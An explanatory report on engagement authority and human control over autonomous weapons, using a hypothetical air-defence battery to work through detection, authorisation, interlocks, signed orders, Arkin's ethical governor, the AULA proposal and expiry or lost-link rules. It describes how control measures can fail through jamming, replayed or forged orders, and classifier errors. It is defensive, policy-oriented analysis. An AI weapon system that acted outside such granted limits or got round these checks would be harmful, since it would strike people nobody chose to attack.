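# Engagement authority and human control in autonomous weapons: safety, security and assurance

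## Autonomous weapons and the steps of an engagement

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Missiles that home on enemy radar emissions and systems that shoot down incoming missiles have met this definition for decades, as Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence (AI) to meet the definition, but more recent designs use it to search for targets. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target), can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets even where jamming blocks radio control.

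Engagement authority is permission to attack, which armed forces restrict. A person can hold it, or a commander can delegate it to a system within limits. Strictly, an engagement is the use of a weapon against one particular target, from the decision to attack to the effect. But that decision depends on what the sensors and software have already produced, so this section starts earlier and follows eight steps: detection, tracking, classification, identification, authorisation, release, effect and assessment.

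### One aircraft, one battery

A hypothetical air-defence battery illustrates the steps of an engagement. Its numbers match no real product. It has a radar, a camera, a device that radios aircraft for a coded reply identifying them as friendly, a stock of interceptor missiles and one operator. The radar detects aircraft at 30 km. They approach at 250 m/s, and the battery must hit them at least 5 km away. The interceptors average 750 m/s.

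An aircraft flying straight in covers the 25 km between detection and the 5 km line in 100 seconds. An interceptor needs 5,000 / 750 ≈ 6.7 seconds to reach that line, so the last useful launch comes about 93 seconds after detection, with the aircraft 6.7 km out. People and software have to complete every step before the launch within those 93 seconds.

When the radar receives an echo, software registers a detection if the echo is far enough above the noise. The operator can choose which sector to search and how sensitive to make the radar, but controls little else at this step. Software also does most of the tracking by joining successive echoes into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. An operator can delete a track that is plainly a rain cloud or split one that has merged two aircraft, but the objects move too fast for anyone to work out their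 headings by hand.

Classification determines what kind of object the track represents (a jet, a helicopter, a flock of geese), and identification determines whose it is. Two air forces may fly the same model of aircraft, so even a perfect classification may not show whose aircraft it is. Software can classify an object from its speed, height and camera image, but the battery relies on its radio query to identify it. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since an airliner does not carry the military codes and a friendly pilot's equipment may have broken. A person can help identify the aircraft using information from outside the battery, by comparing the track with the day's flight plans or calling the next higher headquarters.

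Authorisation is the step at which a track is designated as a target. An operator can approve, refuse or wait. Alternatively, a commander sets conditions in advance, and the software proceeds if the track meets them. The missile cannot leave the launcher without a separate signal, called release consent. A person can withhold this signal with a switch, or software can send it. Software can also time the launch.

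Then the interceptor flies out, homes on the aircraft and explodes. If it launches on detection, the two close at 1,000 m/s and meet after 30 seconds, 22.5 km out. If it launches at the last useful moment, they meet on the 5 km line after 6.7 seconds. Guidance is automatic throughout, and a person can intervene only if the missile was built to receive an abort command.

Assessment means finding out whether the shot worked. The radar may show that the aircraft is still flying, or the operator may see wreckage on the camera. Assessment reduces the time left for the earlier steps if the operator wants the option of a second shot. If judging the first shot takes 10 seconds, the first interceptor has to launch when the aircraft is still 12.2 km away, about 71 seconds after detection. Allowing for a second shot therefore uses 22 of the 93 seconds.

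Militaries often divide this chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood argue that a definition of an autonomous weapon should state which of these functions are autonomous, because the risks differ so much between them. They worry far less about software that tracks a target a person has identified than about software that finds a target for a person to track. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust any single "level of autonomy" for a whole weapon.

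### The three classes

The United States nevertheless sorts whole weapons into classes, mainly by what happens at the authorisation step. The classes come from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

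The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests. The Department of Defense lets the machine acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, provided that the operator controls which targets are selected. Software could therefore do nearly everything in all eight steps of the example battery, and the battery would still count as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which tracks to attack. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. The crew relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that when the missile's seeker switches on, only the chosen target is in view.

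Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous then depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks counts, but a model of aircraft or tank does not. An operator who selects the four jets now on the screen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who tells the battery to attack any bomber of a given type has left the choice of target to the software. The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which adopted its report on 4 September 2026 according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), made much the same distinction. In a United Nations transcript of the group's final session, the chair explained that a weapon that picks its own targets from within a category or class still fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon.

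The distinction is harder to draw once the targets move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks presumed to belong to the formation, it is hard to say whether the brigade's original choice still covers each attack, and the directive does not resolve the question.

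The two definitions also overlap, because the autonomous class depends on what a weapon can do and the semi-autonomous class on what someone intends it to do. A weapon that can choose its own targets fits both if the force using it intends never to let it do so.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the same distinctions by placing the human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these terms with the US classes, and adds that the classes depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than on the technology's sophistication.

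| US class | Loop term | The example battery in this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | The operator approves each track, or one particular flight of aircraft, before any launch |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | On the loop | The software launches at tracks that meet preset conditions; the operator watches and can stop it |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Out of the loop | The software launches at tracks that meet preset conditions; nobody is in a position to stop it |

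The fit is only rough. One approval can cover a whole flight of aircraft, so a semi-autonomous weapon may make several attacks after one human decision. Even when humans are "out of the loop", somebody has chosen to switch the weapon on at that place and time.

All three rows describe the same battery with the same hardware. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on a real system of this kind, which the operator can choose to run with a human in, on or out of the loop.

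The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator *on* the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while the operator supervises. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that once the Altius has found a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. If so, the military has been using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on marketing and an interview.

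The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and attacks them. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the American definition, and the qualifier is fair because the classification depends on how the crew uses the weapon. If the crew sends a Harpy to search an area and attack any hostile radar that switches on, the crew has selected only a type of target, and the weapon selects the particular radar. If the crew has already located one radar and plans the flight so that no other emitter is likely to be within the seeker's view, the Harpy comes close to the "fire and forget" weapons in the semi-autonomous class.

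A ship's close-in defence gun uses radar to shoot at missiles in the last seconds before they hit. When the crew sets it to fire by itself and watches over it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. This use would fall under a Department of Defense provision for defending crewed vessels against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. If the crew sets the gun to wait for a button press, it is semi-autonomous. Supervision of the gun is also weaker than in the example battery, because an operator with a few seconds can stop it only if the mistake is obvious at once.

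Outside observers sometimes cannot establish which mode a weapon was operating in. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between operator and drone. Just Security recounts that some analysts concluded the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

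Lundgren and Wood would define an autonomous weapon by its design and intended functions rather than by its current use. They argue that an armed autonomous drone on a reconnaissance flight is still an autonomous weapon, particularly as its controllers may switch it to strike mode mid-flight. This is the better approach for anyone buying or regulating hardware, and the American rules partly follow it by putting weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes through the approval process for autonomous ones. Judging a single engagement, however, depends on the mode the weapon was in at the time, because that determines who chose the target.

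### What the law requires of an attack

Three duties under the law of armed conflict apply whichever mode the weapon is in. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing when to attack, or calling the attack off when the facts change.

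In the battery, distinction depends largely on classification and identification. Proportionality depends partly on where the wreckage will fall, and an intercept at 22 km may drop it on a town that one at 8 km would have missed. An operator who approves each track can weigh these factors with the track on the screen. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews, a Turkish news outlet, noted in a November 2026 explainer. The people responsible must then weigh much of this beforehand, for targets they can describe only in general terms.

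### Safety, security and unintended engagements

Safety concerns harm from faults and mistakes, while security concerns harm that an adversary causes. The Department of Defense uses "failure" for both, and its list of causes runs from human error, malfunctions and coding errors to cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. This grouping makes some sense, because an operator looking at a friendly aircraft that has not answered the radio query cannot tell whether its transponder is broken or jammed, and the missile would do the same damage in either case.

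The difference matters to engineers because testing can measure how often the query device misses a friendly reply under given conditions, but not how often an enemy will jam the reply frequency. The enemy chooses when to jam, and will do it again if it works. A low fault rate is therefore evidence about safety but little evidence about security. Safety and security failures can also combine, as when jamming clutters the screen and a tired operator approves the wrong track.

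Both kinds of work try to prevent unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may fire) and the commander's intent allow. An attack counts as intended only if the commander or operator meant to attack the real object, not just the symbol on the screen. If an operator approves an attack on track 14 believing it is a bomber, but it is an airliner, the engagement is unintended even if every component worked as specified.

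The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This explicitly rules out preventing unintended engagements by never firing, since a battery that never fired would let every bomber through. The directive gives no figure for acceptable levels, and leaves the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

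## Granting engagement authority

Commanders convey their intent to a weapon through engagement authority. In American air-defence doctrine, a joint force commander holds this authority and may delegate it to a subordinate commander. A usable grant of authority states who may attack, what they may attack, where, until when, and what evidence they need before attacking.

Under that doctrine, one person delegates authority to another. A commander who "delegates" to a machine does something different, because software can't accept a duty or question an order. The commander in effect approves in advance every attack that meets the conditions, including attacks on objects nobody has seen yet.

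### Permission, capability, control and responsibility

A weapon can often do more than it is permitted to do. The example battery can launch at any aircraft within its reach, but its crew has no authority to launch if the commander has forbidden it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after the data link failed, according to Just Security, but operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive.

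Control is the practical ability to change what happens. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone strikes on Russian airfields, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and onboard software could correct a drone's path after the pilot's radio signal dropped. A drone that had lost its signal still had authority to hit its target, but its pilot no longer had control of it. An intruder who breaks into the battery's computer has control without authority.

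A commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly US Army researchers, point out that US Army commanders at every level must ensure that everyone under them follows the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in Australian defence policy, which requires an identifiable officer to answer for each function that uses AI and forbids transferring that accountability to a technology.

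Authority to attack does not make an attack lawful. A crew that knowingly fires on civilians breaks the law even if ordered to do so. A crew can also exceed its authority by destroying a target that is lawful to attack.

### From rules of engagement to a single track

Rules of engagement set the outer limit on engagement authority but rarely specify targets. Military lawyers review the US Army's rules for consistency with the law of armed conflict. Commanders then delegate authority within those rules, and each can delegate no more than they received. A battery may therefore attack only what every level of command above it allows.

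A grant of engagement authority works only if everyone understands it in the same way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for a shared understanding of authorities throughout the chain of command and between partner forces, and want legal and policy advisers to help identify and request the authorities a mission will need. The US Army checks understanding with a confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. Madison and colleagues use the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq to show what can happen without such briefings. Units there relied on radio, communication broke down, and an American A-10 attacked US Marines.

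A machine can't restate an order in its own words. The nearest equivalent would be to run the coded order against a few hundred sample tracks and show the commander which ones the machine would attack.

Air defence commanders have to delegate early because time is so short. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander sets the conditions and limits within which lower control centres can use the commander's authority, depending on the threat and the complexity of the engagements. Commanders can delegate three tools further down, to the tactical level: warnings of how likely an air attack is, fire control orders about particular tracks, and the weapons control status, which has three settings.

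| Setting | What the crew may attack | A track that has not answered the radio query |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | Leave it alone |
| Weapons tight | Only tracks the crew has identified as hostile | Leave it alone until other evidence shows that it is hostile |
| Weapons free | Any track the crew has not identified as friendly | May attack |

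Weapons tight requires evidence that an aircraft is hostile before a crew may fire, while weapons free lets the crew fire unless there is evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Suppose that 100 aircraft cross the example battery's sector in a day: 50 friendly military aircraft, 40 airliners and 10 enemy bombers. If 98% of the friendly military aircraft answer the query, one stays silent, as do all 40 airliners and all 10 bombers. Only 10 of these 51 silent aircraft are hostile, so under weapons free, a crew with no other evidence would have permission to attack 41 aircraft that it should leave alone.

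Flight plans change the result a great deal. If they account for 39 of the airliners, 10 of the 12 remaining unexplained tracks are bombers. Two in twelve is still a terrible error rate, so weapons free makes sense mainly in airspace that commanders have already cleared of friendly and civilian traffic.

Rules of engagement usually require positive identification, which means the force must meet a stated standard of evidence about what the target is before it fires. Madison and colleagues cite the 2015 American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, as a failure of positive identification. The aircrew had permission to strike a different building. The US military's own investigation found that they were looking for that building, but the coordinates they had received pointed to an open field, and they settled on the hospital because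 it roughly matched the description.

The operator's approval is the last link and can fail in the same way. An approval for "track 14" applies to whatever object the software currently labels track 14. If the radar loses a bomber behind a hill and the software gives the same number to an airliner that emerges on the other side, the approval should not carry over to the airliner. Engineers can prevent this by tying each approval to the track's position, speed and history as well as its number, and by requiring a new approval after a break in tracking. Whether the operator had good reason to approve the engagement is a separate question of human judgement at the moment of decision.

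### Bounds on a grant to a machine

A person who approves each attack can refuse a case that looks odd, but software can reject one only on grounds that somebody wrote into it. The limits on the software's authority must therefore exclude cases that a person would have refused. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

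For the example battery in autonomous mode, a grant might look like this:

| Bound | In the grant | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Aircraft flying faster than 200 m/s | Helicopters, light aircraft, geese |
| Area | North of the river, at least 8 km from the town | Wreckage falling on the town |
| Period | 14:00 to 14:30 | Attacks after the situation has changed |
| Number of attacks | Four launches, then ask again | A repeated mistake that empties the launcher |
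| Required evidence | Two unanswered queries, no matching flight plan and a camera image of a bomber | Airliners, and most friendly aircraft with broken equipment |

The bounds on target class and required evidence are only as reliable as the sensors and classification software, which may be wrong. The battery can enforce the period with a clock, the area with a position measurement, and the cap on launches with a counter, none of which depends on classifying the target correctly. If the software starts to mistake every airliner for a bomber, the cap still limits the battery to four launches instead of a full magazine.

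Tighter bounds make a weapon less effective. The camera in this grant will show little at night or through cloud, and a battery that needs a camera image before it can fire would then let bombers through. The commander could drop the camera requirement after dark and shorten the period to compensate, or go back to approving each track. The correct bounds for a weapon therefore depend on where and when it is used.

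### The scattered formation

If a brigade permits a drone swarm to attack "a particular formation of enemy tanks" and the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is hard to say whether the permission still covers each tank.

One could argue that the permission to attack still holds after the vehicles disperse, because the brigade chose those particular vehicles and they are the same vehicles wherever they go. Homing missiles already follow moving targets. If dispersal ended the permission, any tank crew could cancel an attack by driving away from its neighbours.

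But somebody now has to work out which tanks those are. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Software that decides a lone tank in a wood belonged to the formation comes very close to selecting a target. The definition doesn't quite settle the matter, because the department also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets" on their own.

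An invented example shows why the evidence matters. A tank driving cross-country at 20 km/h covers about 6.7 km in the 20 minutes between the sighting and the swarm's arrival, so the formation's tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 km². Suppose that the formation had ten tanks and that the circle also contains three enemy tanks from another unit and two friendly ones. If a drone is equally likely to find any of the fifteen first and attacks the first it finds, it has a one-in-three chance of hitting a tank that the brigade did not select. Even if it recognised and avoided every friendly tank, it would still have a three-in-thirteen chance of hitting one from the other enemy unit.

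If a reconnaissance drone has watched each tank without a break since the brigade made its choice, the tracking data connect each vehicle to that choice, and the permission should cover it. If the swarm has only a description of the tank model and an area to search, the better reading is that the permission does not cover the tanks it finds. Just Security similarly says that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the swarm stays inside its assigned area, and leave it unclear how to hold the approving commander responsible for an unlawful attack.

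An attack on one of the three other enemy tanks may well be lawful. The brigade could have granted permission to attack any enemy tank in the area for the next half hour, but that would have been a decision to use the swarm as an autonomous weapon. It can't turn permission to attack a particular tank into that broader permission after the tanks have moved. Even a tank under continuous watch may need to be reassessed, because the brigade weighed the risk to civilians when the tank stood in an open field, and it may now be parked beside a farmhouse.

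The practical fix is for the grant to require the swarm to request authority again if the tanks are more than, say, 500 m apart when the swarm arrives, or if reconnaissance has lost sight of them. If nobody can answer, what the swarm should do is a question of lost-link behaviour, which comes under withdrawing authority.

### Release consent and interlocks

Orders cannot prevent a short circuit from firing a missile, so engineers put physical barriers called interlocks between the decision and the weapon. Each interlock blocks firing until a particular condition holds. In the example battery, the launcher might need power, then an arming signal, then release consent, then a fire command.

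MIL-STD-1760, the American standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and the weapons it carries, uses a dedicated wire for release consent. Switching the wire on allows the weapon to act on safety-critical commands, which arrive separately over a data connection. Release requires both the consent signal and a command, so neither a corrupted data message nor a wire stuck on can release the weapon by itself. Critical commands also carry a coded check, which makes random noise unlikely to be mistaken for a command.

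In a 2007 safety guide for unmanned systems, the Defense Department tells designers to prevent uncommanded firing, to make the system obey only valid commands from authorised sources, and to keep power away from weapons until as late in the sequence as practical. Firing should require at least two independent, validated messages in the right order. Each must result from a separate action by an authorised source, and the messages should not both originate on the launching platform.

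That last condition fits a remotely piloted drone much better than an autonomous one. A weapon out of radio contact can't receive an outside message when it fires. Its crew could send one message at activation and let the onboard software generate the other, but then the outside message is evidence only that somebody switched the weapon on, not that anybody approved this target.

AOP-52, NATO's guidance on the safety of munitions software, is part of a tradition that applies the same thinking to software. In this tradition, starting a hazardous function should take at least two separate operator actions. Programmers should also represent "safe" and "armed" by distinct patterns of several bits, so that one flipped bit, or a memory location stuck at all ones, can't change "safe" to "armed".

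Weapons have further barriers after launch. A conventional missile or shell typically cannot detonate until its fuze detects two different physical signs of launch, such as strong acceleration followed by spin or airflow. Dropping the weapon on a concrete floor may produce one of these signs but should not produce both.

Two-person approval is the same scheme with more people. Nuclear forces have long used it. Two officers must each act, and the controls are placed so that one person can't operate both. This protects against a rogue or confused individual but takes longer. If the example battery needs 60 seconds to track and identify an aircraft, 33 seconds remain before the last useful launch. Two officers who each need 20 seconds can approve in time if they work simultaneously, but not if the second waits for the first.

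All these measures are better at stopping a shot that nobody ordered than one that somebody ordered by mistake. If the operator believes that an airliner is a bomber, the arming signal, release consent and fire command will all arrive in the correct order. In autonomous mode, release consent can also stop adding protection, because the same program may pick the target and switch on the consent. A better design puts a second computer in control of release consent. This computer has its own clock and position measurement, and it checks only the area, the period and the number of launches, without judging what the target is. A bug in the classifier then can't extend the permission.

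### Authority expressed in software

Some researchers want to encode more of the grant than areas and counters. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known early proposal, an "ethical governor", in work for the US Army in the late 2000s. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks. It checks each proposal against prohibitions, drawn mainly from the law of war, and obligations, drawn from the rules of engagement.

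The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. With no rules loaded, it therefore permits no attacks, which is the right default. If a proposed attack passes this test, the governor compares the available weapons and release positions to find the combination with the least expected harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the military value of the target.

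Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and ran it in simulation. In one scenario, an armed drone held its fire on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. The demonstration showed that the logic works on the facts it receives, but the programmers had supplied those facts, including that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery. The prototype did not determine these facts itself, though doing so is the hard part on a battlefield.

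Blycha and colleagues published a much larger proposal as a preprint in November 2026. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) covers AI agents in general, from purchasing software to drones, and has a section on defence. For a military system it would work roughly as follows:

1. The armed force registers the system, together with a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, against the organisation responsible for it.
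2. A planner writes the mission plan as an ordinary operation order and pairs each relevant paragraph with a machine-readable rule. The rule states a condition and what the system may or may not do.
3. An officer approves the plan, which signs it.
4. Before launch, the system receives the rules and its credentials in a signed package, the "legal envelope".
5. A component called the legal interlock checks every proposed act against the rules. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a person or forward it to a central system that has more information. If it refers an act to a person who approves, it carries out exactly that act and no other.

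In a physical system a dedicated chip would enforce the answer. The rules for a weapon would fix the mission's area, period and target classes. Software agents could delegate to other agents, as when a lead drone directs a swarm, but never more than they hold themselves. In symbols, if $A_0$ is the set of attacks that the commander permits and $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ are the sets passed down at each step, then

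$$A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq A_n.$$

Under ordinary military rules, nobody can delegate more authority than they have. Blycha and colleagues want to guarantee this in the credentials themselves, and acknowledge that the guarantee still needs a formal specification and a proof.

They also propose joint approval for chosen classes of engagement. The credential needed to authorise such an attack exists only as separate pieces. A commander's interlock might hold one piece and a legal officer's another. Each contributes its piece only if its own check allows the attack, so one compromised component can't authorise force by itself.

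This is a good defence against a hacked computer, but "joint approval" doesn't necessarily mean that either officer has seen the target. The interlocks are software, so if both officers wrote their rules in advance and neither set of rules refers the case to a person, the two programs can agree on an attack by themselves. The pieces also have to be brought together, which a drone out of contact can't do at the time of the attack. Loading them all before launch would remove much of the protection.

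The paper compares this kind of advance judgement to that of an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those settings can fairly be called the investor's own. The comparison works well for area and period, but less well for targets. A computer can read a share price exactly, but a classifier can only guess whether something is an enemy tank. An officer who signs a rule about enemy tanks is therefore authorising its use on anything the classifier labels an enemy tank.

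AULA also has less evidence behind it than its detailed description suggests. The worked defence example is a fictional, unarmed search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, with four rules on its chip and two on the central system. Simulations of AI agents with and without AULA are under way at a supercomputing centre, but there are no quantitative results yet. Blycha and colleagues describe their statements about preventing failures as design claims and have not yet written a full threat model. They have not reported how much delay the interlock adds, which matters for a battery that has only seconds to act, and they leave autonomous weapons to a later paper. AULA is therefore still a design, whereas Arkin's group has shown a small mechanism working in simulation on facts supplied by hand.

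### Authentic, fresh and unaltered orders

Every scheme described so far depends on the weapon receiving the same grant that the commander issued. An enemy who can forge a grant doesn't need to defeat the interlocks, because the weapon will open them itself. The Department of Defense therefore requires anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity appropriate to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference.

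If headquarters radios the battery the order "Attack track 14", the battery needs to know that an officer with the right authority sent it. With a digital signature, the officer's equipment uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the battery checks the code with a matching public key. An enemy without the secret key can't produce a valid code, and can't change "14" to "15" because the code would no longer match. Encryption alone does not give this assurance, because it hides what an order says, but an enemy can sometimes alter or resend a message without being able to read it.

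A genuine, unaltered order can still be dangerous if it is old. An enemy could record a signed order on Monday, when track 14 is a bomber, and transmit the recording on Tuesday, when track 14 is an airliner, and the signature would still be valid. The battery therefore needs a way to check that an order is current, and each option has a weakness. An expiry time requires a trustworthy clock, and many military clocks rely on satellite signals that an enemy can fake. A serial number lets the battery reject any order it has already received, but the battery must keep its record of past orders through a power cut, and the number won't reveal that an enemy intercepted and delayed an order. The battery can also send headquarters a random number and require it back inside the signed order. This is the strongest check of the three, but it needs a working link in both directions.

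A valid signature shows only that somebody used the officer's key, and an enemy who captures a command post may be able to use it too. AULA would hold the key in a chip so that a captor can't copy it, though the captor would still have the chip. Blycha and colleagues also want interlocks to reject sensor data whose fingerprint doesn't match the registered version. This would detect an altered radar recording but not deception of the radar itself, because the system would compute a valid fingerprint for the false data.

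### What code leaves out of proportionality

Some legal limits, such as "do not attack inside this boundary", translate into code quite well. Proportionality is much harder to encode because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.

Software can help estimate the harm an intercept might cause. Suppose that wreckage would fall over 0.2 km² of a town with 1,000 people per km². Around 200 people would be in that area, and if each had a 1% chance of injury, the expected number of injuries would be two. The estimate is rough, since it depends on the time of day and on whether people are indoors, but a computer can produce it in time for the decision.

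Military advantage depends on the commander's plans. Stopping a bomber may be worth very little if it is heading for an abandoned runway, but a great deal if it is heading for the only bridge over which a division can retreat. Once the division has crossed, the value drops again. The expected harm is two injuries in each case. For software to weigh those injuries against the advantage, somebody would have to give it a number for the bridge and keep updating that number as the battle changes. Arkin's governor takes such a value as an input, so whoever sets it must still make the hardest part of the judgement.

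During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military needed the Secretary of Defense's approval for strikes it expected to kill around 30 or more civilians. That threshold determined who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. A cap in a weapon's software could work in the same way, blocking an attack or referring it to a higher authority when the estimate of civilian deaths is too high.

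Blycha and colleagues accept the limit and leave distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. People can take account of a fact that nobody listed in advance, such as a column of refugees on the bridge, although they have no formula for proportionality either.

Some grants need far less of this judgement than others. When a ship far from land shoots at an incoming missile, few civilians are usually nearby and the advantage of stopping the missile hardly varies, so a commander can sensibly make the judgement once for a whole watch. Over a town, the number of civilians nearby and the advantage of an attack can both change within minutes. A commander who delegates there has to keep the area small and the period short, or have a person approve each attack.

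## Withdrawing engagement authority

Restricting a weapon to a short period or a small area works only if the weapon stops at the limit. Engagement authority can end in four ways: somebody orders the weapon to stop, the permission expires, the conditions that the commander set no longer hold, or the weapon loses contact with its operator.

| How permission ends | What the weapon must detect | What it should then do |
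|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | A message from someone entitled to send it | Hold fire, and abort any missile that can still receive the command |
| Expiry | The passage of time, on its own clock | Hold fire, then return or disarm |
| Departure from the conditions | Its own position, the target's position, a break in tracking, the number of shots fired | Hold fire and ask the operator |
| Loss of contact | The absence of messages that should have arrived | Disputed: hold fire, return, disarm, or continue to a target that a person has already selected |

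Holding fire is simple for the example battery, which can sit on the ground with its launcher switched off. A drone in the air has to go somewhere. If it flies home, an enemy who follows it may find the crew. If it disarms itself and comes down, it may hit a house or give the enemy a nearly intact drone. (A supplier that can disable a weapon's software can also stop it, but that is a capability and not a form of command.)

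### Aborting an interceptor

Suppose the battery fires at the last useful moment, when its interceptor needs 6.7 seconds to reach the aircraft at 5 km, and the operator then sees that something is wrong. If the operator takes 4 seconds to notice, decide and press the abort button, and the command takes another 0.5 seconds to reach the missile, the error has to become apparent within

$$6.7 - 4 - 0.5 = 2.2 \text{ seconds}$$

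of launch. By then the missile has flown about 1.6 km. Few errors will show up in those 2.2 seconds that weren't already visible before launch, although a friendly aircraft's late reply to the radio query is one.

An interceptor launched on detection flies for 30 seconds, which leaves 25.5 seconds for the error to become apparent. Early shots are therefore easier to abort, but the crew knows less about the target when firing them.

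Software could abort faster than an operator. If the battery keeps querying the aircraft during the missile's flight and aborts automatically on a valid friendly reply, a reply up to 6.2 seconds after launch can still save the aircraft. Automating the abort is less controversial than automating the decision to fire, because a fault in it can only cancel an attack. Without an automatic abort, an operator supervising close shots can rarely correct the first mistake, but may be able to stop the next launch.

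### Expiry and renewal

A stop order withdraws engagement authority only if the weapon receives it. Authority that expires after a set time ends without a message, even if the enemy jams the radio or kills the operator. To time the expiry, the weapon needs only an onboard counter of elapsed time, which an enemy can't change by faking satellite signals.

A loitering munition that flies at 30 m/s can travel 36 km on a 20-minute permission. If the operator has to renew the permission every 60 seconds, it can travel only 1.8 km after the last renewal. Since it can turn in any direction, the area it can reach falls from about 4,100 km² to about 10 km².

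The cost of frequent renewal is that the munition depends on its radio. Suppose that the operator's equipment sends a renewal every 5 seconds and that jamming destroys 90% of the messages at random. The permission lapses when 12 messages in a row fail. If each message fails with probability $q$, the average number of messages sent before $n$ in a row fail is

$$\frac{q^{-n} - 1}{1 - q}.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $n = 12$, that is about 25 messages, so the permission lasts about two minutes on average. If the munition can instead go 5 minutes without a renewal, 60 messages in a row must fail before the permission lapses, and the average rises to nearly eight hours, probably longer than the munition can fly. The munition can then travel 9 km after its last contact instead of 1.8 km. The longer limit helps against partial jamming, but a jammer strong enough to block every message defeats both schemes.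 Real jamming is also less random than this calculation assumes.

A grant also has to state whether an attack must begin or end before the permission expires. The Department of Defense requires weapons to *complete* engagements within the intended period, so if the battery's permission ends at 14:30, it should start its last 6.7-second shot by 14:29:53.

### Leaving the permitted conditions

A weapon can detect that it has left its permitted area only if it can determine its position, but satellite navigation is often jammed when the radio is. Suppose that a drone without satellite signals estimates its position with an error of up to 5% of the distance flown. After 20 km it may be up to 1 km from its estimated position, so it should hold fire within 1 km of the boundary. If it can't estimate its position at all, it should act as if it were outside the area. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without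 GPS and constant communication* worried about a drone flying 200 km on its own (almost two hours at 30 m/s), because an error on the way could turn it into a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

The conditions can also change at the target. A weapon tracking a truck can detect the truck entering a forbidden area, but it will detect a school bus pulling up alongside only if it was built to recognize school buses. If the crew sees the bus through another drone's camera, they need a working link to the weapon to withdraw permission.

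### The American wording, 2012 and 2023

When the Department of Defense rewrote its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, it added a limit on area to the existing limit on time. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

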